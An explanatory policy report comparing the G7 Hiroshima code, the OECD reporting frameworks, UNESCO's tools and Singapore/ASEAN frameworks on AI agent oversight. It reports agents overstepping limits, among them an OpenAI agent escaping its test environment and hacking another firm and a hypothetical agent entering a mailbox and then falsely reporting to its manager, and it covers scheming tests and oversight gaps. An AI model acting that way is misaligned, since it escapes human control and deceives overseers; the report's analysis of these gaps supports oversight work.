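The list later reached EU law. The AI Act's recital on systemic risk repeats the G7's awkward phrase "risks from models of making copies of themselves" word for word. A voluntary text thus supplied wording for a binding one within a year, but that wording was new in 2023 and was not part of the OECD's principles.

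### From the code to a questionnaire

In the code, the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations carried out the actions. It gave this job to the OECD in 2024, under Italy's presidency, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with companies and launched it in February 2025. The questions fall under seven themes, which together cover the eleven actions.

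The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, consists mostly of open questions. Twenty-five organisations answered it in 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that writing the reports was useful to the companies as well as to outsiders, and that the flexible format attracted a wide range of participants. The format also made the reports hard to compare, since Anthropic's was 10 pages long and Microsoft's was 60.

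The OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It combines tick-boxes with written answers, indicates which questions suit model developers, application developers and deployers, and includes several questions on agents. The first version left out most of the G7's list of risks, and the second restored only part of it.

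| Does the text mention it? | G7 code, 2023 | Questionnaire, 2025 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | Yes | No | Yes, as an example of a capability threshold |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | No | Yes, as an example of a capability threshold |
| Self-replicating models | Yes | No | No, though "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities" is an example |
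| Models that train other models | Yes | No | No |
| AI agents | Only tool use and control of physical systems | No | Yes, in several questions |
| Models that deceive their developers | No | No | No |

The OECD may have left out self-replication because it wanted small firms to take part, and most of them have no reason to test for it. But version 2.0 already distinguishes between kinds of organisation, so the OECD could have asked only model developers about self-replication.

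Version 2.0 also reuses the 2019 wording, quoting the OECD's clause on foreseeable use and misuse in a note to the first question. Directly below, the OECD offers dangerous capability thresholds as one way to classify risks, an idea that came from the companies' own frameworks. The old clause evidently didn't prevent the drafters from adding the thresholds.

### One action, from the code to a company's answer

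Under Action 1 of the code, developers should use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" and pay attention to the listed risks, including self-replication. One resulting request in the 2025 questionnaire is to describe how the organisation tests whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage".

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a fairly detailed account of the company's testing. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them. Two independent organisations tested a later model, o1. METR set it tasks in autonomy and AI research, and Apollo tested it for scheming, which roughly means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI also says that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with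 a "Critical" score needs them before further development.

OpenAI therefore reported tests for autonomy and deception, although the OECD had asked about neither. But its answer doesn't include the results. A reader has to follow a link to another OpenAI document to learn how o1 behaved.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers the reader to a section of the company's website. That section may well be more informative than OpenAI's paragraphs. However, a reader comparing the two companies would have to work from documents with different structures, and either company could later change its pages.

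In version 2.0, an organisation can tick "independent third-party red teaming" and indicate whether a national AI safety institute took part. It can also tick a box for methods of identifying risks from agents and describe those methods. Another question covers the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable". Governments left that word undefined in 2019, and the OECD still lets each organisation define it. Organisations without formal thresholds can describe their policies instead.

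Most questions have a field for the tools and metrics used, but organisations enter the name of a metric, not its value. If the maker of the German speech recogniser filled in the form, it could write "drop in accuracy under background noise" without giving the 7-point figure.

### What the OECD checks

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that a reporting organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They don't assess whether the answers are true. The OECD gives no scores, and a listing does not certify that the organisation complies with the code.

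An organisation can lose its listing for acting inconsistently with its report or knowingly giving false information. The OECD doesn't verify answers, so evidence of either would probably have to come from a journalist, a former employee or a regulator.

Version 2.0 of the framework includes a checkbox for "isolated and secure test environments". A company in the position OpenAI was in before its agent hacked Hugging Face could have truthfully ticked this box, because it had an isolated environment. The tick would not have shown whether that environment could contain the agent.

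### What the 2026 reports contain

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* draws on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. The OECD's list of participants includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations pledged in May to take part. Two of them, Mistral AI and SoftBank, were not on the 2026 list as of 19 November but have until 15 January 2027 to be included in the next analysis.

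Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi studied what the 31 reports contain about agents in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December. They found that 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Of these 26:

- 20 (77%) report specific ways of identifying risks from agents
- 16 describe how they deal with agents in managing risk over a system's life
- 8 (31%) describe assessing the whole system, including its tools, data, memory and connections to other systems, and not the model alone

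The last figure is the most worrying. The travel-cost agent from the earlier example could get into the finance director's mailbox only because somebody had connected it to the company's email. Even a careful assessment of the model alone would miss this. The better method is to check which tools each AI product can reach and what the product could do without human action. This doesn't seem to require a large safety team, since one of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees.

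These percentages count what organisations described, which may differ from what they do. Some of the other 18 organisations may assess whole systems without mentioning it, and some of the eight may do less than they wrote. All 31 volunteered, so firms that pay little attention to the risks of agents are probably underrepresented.

### Limits on autonomy, and missing tests

Version 2.0 lists four main kinds of control for agents: limits on what they can do, human oversight, monitoring, and logs of their actions. Another question covers the ability to interrupt a sequence of actions or revoke authority delegated to the agent. Two firms could tick the same oversight box even if one requires approval for every payment and the other has a stop button that nobody monitors.

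Interviews give a better idea of how organisations use such controls. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners at 25 organisations, including developers, companies that use agents and government bodies. A summary from the Korean PyTorch user community, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), reports that none had deployed agents with unlimited autonomy. They typically fixed the scope of an agent's task and required a person to approve irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting data. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, similarly advises restricting agents' access to tools and outside systems.

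Such a rule would stop an agent from emptying a bank account, but it might let the travel-cost agent read the mailbox. A firm could easily class reading an email as reversible because it deletes nothing and spends no money, even though nobody can make a leaked secret confidential again.

The interviews are also limited as evidence. The researchers contacted 74 organisations and 25 agreed to talk, nine of them Japanese. A firm that did not control its agents would have had little reason to accept. The researchers did not measure how well the controls worked, and the organisations would have found that difficult too, because they reported a shortage of tools for evaluating agents as one of their main problems.

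### Evidence for the enabling hypothesis

The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019. Less than four and a half years later, the G7 had built on them to address self-replicating models, without having to amend the OECD text or work around it. This is good evidence against the view that early principles locked later drafters in.

The Hiroshima code is weaker evidence that the OECD's 2019 principles helped. The White House commitments had covered most of the same risks three months earlier, so governments and companies could evidently write such a list from scratch. The OECD text probably saved the G7 from renegotiating basic aims that its members had already accepted. The OECD also had staff who could turn the code into a questionnaire and publish the answers, which may have mattered more than the wording of the principles. The gaps in the questionnaire also suggest that the principles had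 little effect. For example, it doesn't ask about self-replication, although its drafters could have copied a line about it from the code and nothing in the principles prevented them.

One could object that none of this amounts to a safety standard. Neither the code nor the questionnaire provides a method for testing an agent for self-replication or defines what result counts as failure. A company can answer every question, appear on the OECD's website and still release a dangerous model. The listing might even reassure customers who don't read the disclaimer, which is the false assurance Mittelstadt warned about.

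The objection is correct about the present, but comparable reports could help people write a standard later. Committees often start from what firms already do, and 31 sets of answers to the same questions show which practices are common and which are rare. The 2026 reports show that identifying agent risks is fairly common but assessing whole systems is not, so a committee could begin with whole-system assessment. The OECD also invites organisations to add the tools they use to a public catalogue, where drafters can look for candidate methods.

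So far, however, there is no sign that a standards committee has used the reports in this way. They lack the information a committee would most need to set a pass mark, which is how often systems fail under stated conditions. The OECD could ask for this in the existing metrics field. The seller of the travel-cost agent would then report how many of 1,000 test runs included a stray password and how many ended in an unauthorised entry. Some companies would probably stop reporting if they had to publish such numbers, particularly while the scheme is voluntary and their competitors can stay out.

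## UNESCO's recommendation and its assessment tools

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, addressed its AI principles mainly to governments, whereas the G7 wrote its code for companies. About 300 participants from 102 member states negotiated the text in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), and the member states adopted it on 23 November. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy, from data to gender equality and culture. Governments apply it voluntarily. The text includes a clause against mass surveillance, but some of the 193 member states were already using AI for it, as IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out.

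### Leaving AI undefined

The OECD adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019 and replaced it four years later. UNESCO tried to avoid this problem by declining to give "one single definition of AI", reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead, it describes AI systems as able to process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control.

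The next paragraph of the recommendation comes close to a definition anyway. It describes AI systems as combining models and algorithms that produce "a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks", and as operating with varying degrees of autonomy. It lists prediction and decision-making only as examples of outcomes, which leaves room for the text and images that the OECD added as "content" in 2023. It also doesn't mention human-defined objectives, so it avoids the OECD's difficulty over whose objectives count.

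This loose description made the recommendation easier to extend. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), one of two tools that followed, covers generative AI and mentions ChatGPT, and UNESCO didn't have to amend the recommendation first. The advantage over the OECD is fairly small, though, because the OECD thought its old definition already covered generative AI.

UNESCO's description of AI is harder to build a standard on, because a standard has to specify which products it covers and the description leaves even simple cases unclear. For example, two certifiers could reasonably disagree about whether a credit-scoring program is AI if a bank's staff wrote all its rules by hand. The program has no capacity to learn, which suggests that it isn't AI, but UNESCO's list of AI methods includes "machine reasoning", which suggests that it is.

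UNESCO's recommendation leaves AI undefined, though a standards committee could write its own definition, as ISO did. In UNESCO's impact assessment, project teams have to describe their system by sector, business function and breadth of deployment. UNESCO based this part on the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems. Leaving AI undefined therefore postponed the work of choosing categories, and the OECD's were available by the time UNESCO needed them.

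### Control that people cede

UNESCO's recommendation addresses autonomy more directly than the OECD's 2019 safety principle. When a decision is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death, "final human determination should apply". People may choose to rely on AI, but "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". The same paragraph concludes that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems".

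The word "cede" suggests that an AI system has only as much control as somebody has handed over, as does the OECD's account of autonomy. That fits a hospital that lets a program decide which patients to treat first, but not the travel-cost agent, whose manager never decided to give it control of the mailbox. UNESCO's oversight principle also lacks an equivalent of the stop button in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

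The clause on irreversible decisions can fairly be read as prescribing a result. If an agent makes such a decision without authority, no human has made the final determination, and whoever deployed the agent has failed to follow the clause. But the clause applies to decisions that "are understood to have" an irreversible impact, so somebody has to recognise them in advance, which is difficult when an agent works out its own steps.

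The safety principle would be a better starting point for a test. UNESCO describes safety risks as "unwanted harms", without the OECD's references to foreseeable use or appropriate functioning, so the principle covers harm from behaviour that nobody foresaw. UNESCO also called for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". The IEEE describes its standard 7001 in almost the same words. Work on that standard began before work on the recommendation, so in this case UNESCO probably took its wording from the standard.

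### The readiness assessment for countries

In the recommendation, UNESCO promised a tool for assessing countries and another for assessing AI projects. UNESCO launched both in Prague in December 2022.

UNESCO's tool for countries, the *Readiness assessment methodology*, has five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological. Each dimension breaks down into categories and then into indicators, some of them numerical.

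Chile was the first country to complete the assessment and publish its report, according to Indice Latam. A consulting firm hired by UNESCO did the work with the Chilean government in less than a year. The assessment led to recommendations for updating Chile's national AI policy and developing its institutions. UNESCO describes the report as the first stage of a larger project in four countries. Cambodia's report found no finalised AI strategy and somewhat fragmented institutions, according to the OECD's entry for the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). In India, UNESCO and its partners consulted more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

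UNESCO was working with more than fifty countries when Chile's report came out. The number has probably grown, since AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan started its assessment in May 2026. But these figures include countries that have not finished the assessment. They are also weak evidence of how safe AI systems are, because a country could do well on all five dimensions without anyone there having tested an agent.

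### The impact assessment for a hiring agent

The Ethical Impact Assessment is for individual projects. Developers can use it, but UNESCO wrote it mainly for officials who buy AI systems, such as those at a ministry that wants to buy the hiring agent from the earlier example.

The first four steps establish whether the project should go ahead at all:

1. The ministry describes the agent, its purpose and its users. It states whether the agent relies on an off-the-shelf model and lists the risks that come with any such dependency.
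2. It explains why it needs AI and whether a simpler method would do. It also rules out social scoring and mass surveillance, and considers whether the effects would be hard to reverse. A rejected candidate might lose the job for good.
3. It names the people responsible and considers whose perspectives the project team lacks.
4. It plans how to consult those affected, including whoever has the least power to influence the system. Here that would be the applicants.

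The other seven steps cover safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness. In each one, the ministry answers questions about its safeguards and then lists possible benefits and harms. For each harm, it rates the likelihood, rates the gravity from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic", identifies who would suffer and for how long, and judges how easy the damage would be to repair. It also describes the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately.

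The rating for likelihood is harder to give than it looks. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 0.3% of applicants and the ministry receives 10,000 applications a year. It should expect about 30 wrongful rejections, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.

An official would tick "low" when thinking about a single applicant but "very high" when thinking about the whole year. UNESCO defines likelihood as the probability that the impact will occur, which favours "very high" but doesn't specify a period or a number of uses. UNESCO suggests considering the motives of users and developers, national laws, and users' understanding of AI. This list, which UNESCO presents as incomplete, doesn't include test results.

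### Would the questions reveal autonomy or deception?

Several questions come close. The table gives honest answers that the ministry might receive about the hiring agent.

| Question, in brief | Possible answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone test the system before use? | Yes, on past applications | Whether it reports its own actions truthfully |
| Does the model gain abilities from data in the field? | No, its parameters are fixed | What the agent learns from notes it keeps between tasks |
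| Does the system have authority to make decisions that affect people? | Yes, once a supervisor approves | What it does without authority |
| Can a person override its decisions? | Yes | Whether anyone would notice a decision that needs overriding |
| Is there a record of all its decisions? | Yes | Whether the record matches the reasons it gives |

The record of decisions would be the most useful safeguard, but neither UNESCO nor IEEE 7001 requires anyone to compare it with the agent's explanations. An agent that misled its supervisor could therefore pass through all eleven steps.

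In one of its security questions, UNESCO asks "how would you know?" if someone had corrupted the data or manipulated the system. UNESCO could ask the same question about false reports from the agent by adding one line. A thoughtful team could also raise the problem without a prompt, because UNESCO encourages teams to consider all outcomes and brainstorm unlikely scenarios.

Another passage could discourage them. Under public awareness, UNESCO gives the example of a harmful system that spreads "the common misconception that AI systems have agency" by using phrases like "I think". This was a sensible warning about chatbots that seem human, but an official could conclude from it that software never takes steps of its own. The hiring agent chooses many of its steps, whether or not one calls this agency.

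The weakness on testing comes from the tool, not the principles. In the recommendation, UNESCO said that developers should broadly test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market, as part of the impact assessment and in real-world conditions if needed. In the tool, UNESCO turned this into a question about whether testing had taken place. The change is understandable, since procurement officials can rarely run such tests themselves. UNESCO suggests that officials send bidders any questions they cannot answer themselves, but bidders want the contract and so have a reason to give reassuring answers.

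### What the pilots changed

UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a public-sector innovation lab at a Chilean university, tried out the impact assessment in three countries. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI* describes pilots on Chatico, Bogotá's chatbot for residents, on systems at five Peruvian public bodies, and on a private Paraguayan firm's chatbot for company data. Teams typically needed one or two sessions of about half a day, far less than the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice. Half a day may be enough to discover that nobody is responsible for a chatbot, but it is too short to test what an agent does over long tasks.

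In Bogotá, the assessment raised practical questions about how the city managed residents' data and whether it governed the chatbot adequately. Participants said the assessment started conversations about responsible AI that their organisations had not been having. These results are useful, but Apolitical notes that the published record doesn't show what the institutions then changed.

The best-documented change is to the tool itself, which UNESCO is revising based on participants' suggestions. They wanted an interactive online version, plainer language, separate modules for different needs, and more environmental and social indicators. None of the suggestions that Apolitical reports concerns agents or testing. This may be because of the systems in the pilots, since a team assessing a city chatbot has little reason to ask about unauthorised actions.

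### Little sign of influence on technical standards

Governments have used the recommendation, but there is little evidence that it has shaped technical standards. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence* reported that nearly 30 countries were drawing on it. The European Commission had agreed to a €4 million programme with UNESCO to help the least developed countries write legislation. Some of the resulting laws or procurement rules may cite the recommendation, but it is hard to find a clear case where it supplied a specific technical requirement.

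Peru shows how indirect the influence can be. Five of its public bodies piloted UNESCO's tool, but the checklists in the Government of Peru's *Estándares éticos de la IA para el gobierno digital del Perú* (ethical standards for AI in digital government) include questionnaires from the EU expert group's 2020 checklist and guidelines from the World Health Organization. The document may use UNESCO's principles elsewhere, but the government wanted ready-made questions and took at least some of them from other organisations.

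UNESCO's mandate is a better explanation than the wording of the recommendation. The wording is unlikely to be the main reason, because UNESCO explicitly asked for measurable standards and left drafters free to define AI as they liked. UNESCO addresses AI ethics only within its mandate, with special attention to education, science, culture and communication. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot propose laws or commission standards to support them. The United States, home to many leading AI developers, was also not a member of UNESCO in 2021.

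The audience also matters, because a government without a national AI strategy probably needs a data-protection law and some trained officials before it needs a pass mark for robustness. UNESCO also designed its tools partly as an alternative to detailed rules. In a leaflet about the recommendation, it explains that the tools address "the impossibility of codifying and regulating every single aspect of AI" without stifling innovation. That aim is reasonable for an impact assessment, but a standards committee has to codify at least some requirements.

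UNESCO is unlikely to take on much technical work soon. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) reports that board members discussed budget constraints and the effects of countries leaving the organisation in October 2025. UNESCO could add a question about false reports to the revised impact assessment at very little cost and without reopening the recommendation.

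## Singapore's framework and the ASEAN guide

Singapore had already published advice for companies that use AI when UNESCO wrote its impact assessment, which was mainly for officials who buy AI. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) adapted its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) from a June 2018 discussion paper and released it four months before the OECD adopted its principles. The second edition, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), came a year later and drew on Singapore's work in OECD and EU expert groups.

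PDPC chose not to write another list of principles. It took two common ones, that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair and that AI should be human-centric, and concentrated on what a company should do about them. The advice covers four areas:

- internal governance: who in the company answers for its AI
- human involvement: how far people take part in the AI's decisions
- operations: how the company handles data and maintains its models
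- communication: what the company tells customers and staff

### What ASEAN took over

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) turned this national advice into regional advice for its then ten members. Its digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*.

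The evidence that the ASEAN guide borrowed from Singapore's framework is unusually good. ASEAN (2024) cites the framework, uses the same four areas and reprints long passages with few changes. It also repeats a grammatical error, describing a method "to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite". The guide also cites the OECD, the EU's expert group and UNESCO, and it has seven principles, compared with Singapore's two.

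| | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 | ASEAN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mainly machine learning | "Traditional" AI | Generative AI |
| Main readers | Companies | Companies, with some advice for governments | ASEAN policymakers |
| Principles | Two | Seven | The same seven |
| Structure | Four areas | The same four | Nine areas |
| Choosing human involvement | Probability and severity of harm | The same, plus three levels of risk | The 2024 method still applies |
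| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Recommendations only |

ASEAN expanded its AI guide to cover generative AI in January 2025 (Juwita, 2025, *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*). The expansion has the same nine areas, from accountability to "AI for public good", as a framework for generative AI that Singapore had published eight months earlier.

ASEAN (2025) keeps the 2024 definitions unless it specifies otherwise. They list predictions, recommendations and decisions as a system's outputs, but not "content", which the OECD had added in November 2023. ASEAN (2025) describes generative AI separately, so the old definition doesn't seem to have caused its drafters any trouble.

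Companies do not have to follow the guide, and it does not replace any national law or commit ASEAN's members to a voluntary approach. Vietnam's binding AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, compares it to the EU's because it sets stricter requirements for systems that can do more harm. The law gives firms a year to bring existing systems into line, or 18 months in finance, healthcare and education.

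### A person in, over or out of the loop

The part of the framework that matters most for autonomy is its method for deciding how closely people should supervise a system. A company first settles what it wants the AI for and what harm a wrong decision could do. It then rates the probability and the severity of that harm as low or high, which gives a matrix with four cells. Finally, it chooses one of three arrangements:

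- in the loop: the AI recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor considers a suggested diagnosis
- over the loop: a person supervises and can take over, as a driver can change a route that a navigation system has planned
- out of the loop: the AI decides and nobody can override it, as with product recommendations in an online shop

The EU's experts published a similar scheme three months after Singapore's first edition. Its third category was a human "in command", and it had no category for decisions made without human involvement.

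Suppose a bank wants AI to decide on home loans. A wrong refusal could keep a family from buying a house, and a wrong approval could leave it with a debt it can't repay, so the severity of harm is high. The bank estimates that 3% of decisions would be wrong. PDPC sets no boundary between low and high probability, leaving it to each sector, so two banks could put the same system in different cells of the matrix. But the severity alone is a strong reason to keep a loan officer in the loop.

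A footnote in the second edition lists further considerations: whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether a person can feasibly take part. In lending, a person can take part because a loan officer can read the file before the bank sends its answer. To make a real decision, the officer needs to know which factors the model used and how much weight each had.

According to Computer Weekly, the Singaporean bank DBS considered the matrix and put people over the loop for a model that detects money laundering. Suade Labs, whose software helps banks with regulatory reporting, also used the method and kept people in the loop because a wrong suggestion could be expensive and recognising one took expertise.

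The matrix is less clear about frequent small mistakes. PDPC's worked example is an online shop that recommends food. PDPC leaves people out of the loop there because the harm is slight, however often the recommendations are wrong. *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (PDPC, 2020) explains that the customer can still say no. ASEAN, however, classes a system as high-risk if it has high severity "and/or" high probability of harm, and wants people to control such systems closely. Read literally, this would include a shop whose recommendations are often wrong, although ASEAN also uses product recommendations as its example of leaving people out. The wording is probably just loose, but it means the two texts disagree about how closely people should control an agent that makes many small mistakes.

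### Sixty small decisions

Now suppose that the bank replaces its loan model with an agent that handles the whole application. The agent reads bank statements, labels each deposit as salary, gift or transfer, looks up the employer, estimates living costs and drafts a decision. This takes 60 small decisions. If each has a 0.5% chance of a mistake that matters, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in an application is

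1 − (1 − 0.005)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.26.

The matrix leads to opposite conclusions about human involvement depending on what the bank counts as a decision. If the bank assesses each decision in a loan file separately, errors look unlikely and nearly harmless, which favours leaving people out of the loop. If it assesses the file as a whole, about a quarter of files are flawed and the loan could change someone's life, which favours keeping people involved.

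PDPC measures harm from a decision that an organisation makes "about that individual", which suggests rating the whole application. The loan officer would then review the agent's recommendation at the end. But if the agent labelled a freelance designer's fees as gifts at step 9, the income figure would be far too low. The other 51 steps could still be correct given that figure, so the officer would see a consistent file and miss the mistake.

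The officer could check every step instead. At 15 seconds each, that takes 15 minutes per application, or 125 hours of work a day for a bank with 500 applications a day. PDPC and ASEAN both accept that a person in the loop can be infeasible, with high-speed trading as their example. ASEAN also recommends a person in the loop when harm is both severe and likely. Neither explains what a company should do when harm is severe and likely but review is infeasible. PDPC comes closest, advising that safety-critical systems should be able to shut down safely if human control isn't possible, but few people would call a loan agent safety-critical.

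The method also requires someone to know in advance which decisions the agent will make. Nobody would have placed "open the finance director's mailbox" on the matrix for the travel-cost agent, because nobody expected the agent to do that. ASEAN suggests that teams ask which actions "will be autonomously performed by the AI agent". That was a good question for 2024, but a team can only answer it fully if the agent follows a fixed procedure.

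### How AI Verify turned principles into tests

The 2020 framework told companies what to consider but gave them nothing to run. In 2022 PDPC and IMDA, the digital regulator, launched AI Verify, a testing framework with software that companies can use on their own models. It covers 11 principles, and only three of them have technical tests:

| How a company checks the principle | Principles |
|---|---|
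| Technical tests and process checks | Fairness, explainability, robustness |
| Process checks only | Transparency, reproducibility, safety, security, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and social and environmental well-being |

In a process check, the company answers questions about what it has done and provides documents as evidence, while in a technical test the software measures the model. ASEAN describes the fairness test as checking whether a system produces different outcomes for different groups, such as men and women. If the bank's original loan model approved 72% of men and 64% of women, the test would show a gap of 8 percentage points. The bank would still have to decide whether differences in income explained the gap, and whether 8 points was acceptable, because AI Verify sets no pass mark.

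The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to a prediction. It calculates this from the model's behaviour, so a model cannot pass by generating a plausible explanation. This advantage is lost with a loan agent built on a language model, because the agent's explanation is just more text from the same model.

The three principles with technical tests are the ones for which researchers already had measures that software could compute. Human oversight is just as important for a loan, but testing it would mean watching loan officers at work. The division therefore probably reflects the available tools more than the wording of the principles.

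IMDA and NIST published a mapping between AI Verify and the NIST framework in October 2023, and a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 followed in 2024. By matching similar items in each pair of texts, the mappings show that a company can reuse much of its evidence, which saves money if it has customers in several countries. They don't show that one text came from the other, since AI Verify is older than both the final NIST framework and the ISO standard. They also can't provide a pass mark, because neither NIST nor ISO set one.

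### Tests for generative AI and agents

AI Verify's original tests suited models that classify things or predict numbers. The AI Verify Foundation, a public-private partnership in Singapore, developed Project Moonshot to test applications built on language models. According to ASEAN, this free toolkit combines benchmarks with automated red teaming and presents the scores in reports managers can read. ASEAN suggests that its members develop benchmarks for the region's own languages and cultures, and agree on a list of preferred testing tools. It also wants developers to aim for measurable standards of acceptable results, though what counts as acceptable safety may still depend on the developer or deployer.

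Later trials have tested behaviour that AI Verify had left to process checks. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes one at City Developments, a Singaporean property company with an internal agent that answers questions about the business. Knovel, a consultancy, logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions, such as one about a hotel's revenue from a property manager's account. It then compared the answers with those given to people who were allowed to know. This tested data governance directly, whereas a process check would only have shown whether the company had access rules.

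In another trial, Google and three Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and the testers checked whether it left out personal details that the application didn't need. It included them in a significant number of cases. Judging from the logs of its reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed that it had to pass on everything it knew.

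### What the 2026 framework for agents changes

Singapore launched the first version of this framework on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the framework builds on the 2020 one. It is also voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA published a revised version in May, after comments from more than 60 companies.

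IMDA holds that the existing principles still apply and only need translating for agents. This understates how much it changed.

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company assesses | The harm from a decision about a person or organisation | What the agent can reach, change and undo, and how freely it acts |
| Autonomy | Chosen after the risk assessment | Also a factor in the risk assessment |
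| Human control | One of three arrangements | Approval at chosen checkpoints, with automated monitoring |
| Acceptable risk | The company decides | The company decides |

Companies still assess risk by likelihood and impact, but they now examine an agent's tools and permissions, so they don't need a complete list of the agent's decisions. Reversibility, previously in a footnote, is now part of the main assessment. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight "becomes impractical at scale". It therefore recommends limiting what an agent can do before deciding who should oversee it. It prefers blocking a tool outright to telling the agent not to use it, because the agent may not follow the instruction.

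Under IMDA's framework, the travel-cost agent would have had no access to the company's email, or a person would have had to approve its attempt to get in. IMDA lists access to a system outside an agent's normal work as a reason for a checkpoint.

The advice is harder to apply to the loan agent. Labelling a deposit is neither irreversible nor unusual, and it hardly looks high-stakes, so a company could follow the advice and put no checkpoint there. IMDA warns, though, that one mistake can spread through later steps, and it recommends testing the entire workflow as well as the final output. OCBC, another Singaporean bank, found a practical compromise for an agent that drafts reports on the sources of customers' wealth. A person reviews the work after the agent has assessed the income documents, and again at the end. A similar checkpoint would give the loan officer a chance to notice the designer's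 missing income before 51 more steps depended on it.

Dayos, a software company, shows how far a firm can take the older method. It sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Severity comes from the 2020 matrix and the other two criteria are in its footnote, though Dayos may have chosen them independently. Dayos didn't include probability, the other half of the matrix. The agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and doesn't handle the remaining 10%. Dayos counts requests for access as fully reversible, which is questionable because people can remember what they read after Dayos withdraws their access.

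IMDA also wants companies to check that human approval still works. One measure is the override rate, the share of an agent's actions that people reject or change. If e is the agent's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and reviewers never reject a correct action, the override rate is

r = e × c.

A rate of 0.4% could mean that the agent errs 0.5% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, or that it errs 2% of the time and they catch 20%. IMDA is right to say only that a low rate "may signal" rubber-stamping. The company would have to plant some errors to find out which it was.

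### Deception, and what ASEAN may do next

In 2024, ASEAN used the term deception for people using AI to deceive, or designing products that trick customers into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 2025, it discussed persuasive mistakes and impersonation, but left loss of control and misaligned agents for "future consideration". It reported a broad consensus that current technology could not escape human constraint. Within eighteen months, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked another company.

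The 2026 framework also has no category for deception by an agent. IMDA lists five kinds of harm: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It attributes them to agents that "malfunction", much as the OECD's 2019 safety principle suggested. "Unauthorised actions" covers what the agent did in the mailbox, but not its false report to the manager afterwards.

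In the closest passage, IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. Yet IMDA also suggests logging this reasoning so that users can verify it, and it presents as good practice a Workday recruiting agent that explains each recommendation. A company that took the warning seriously would check such explanations. If it followed IMDA's advice to monitor an agent's conversations with users separately from its use of tools, it could compare the two records, which would reveal some false reports. IMDA recommends the separate records for locating faults and doesn't mention this comparison.

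The omission probably reflects the document's case studies, which come from companies that mostly worry about errors, leaks and attacks. The 2020 wording is a poor explanation, because IMDA wrote a new list of risks, revised the document within four months and has asked readers whether the list should include other risks.

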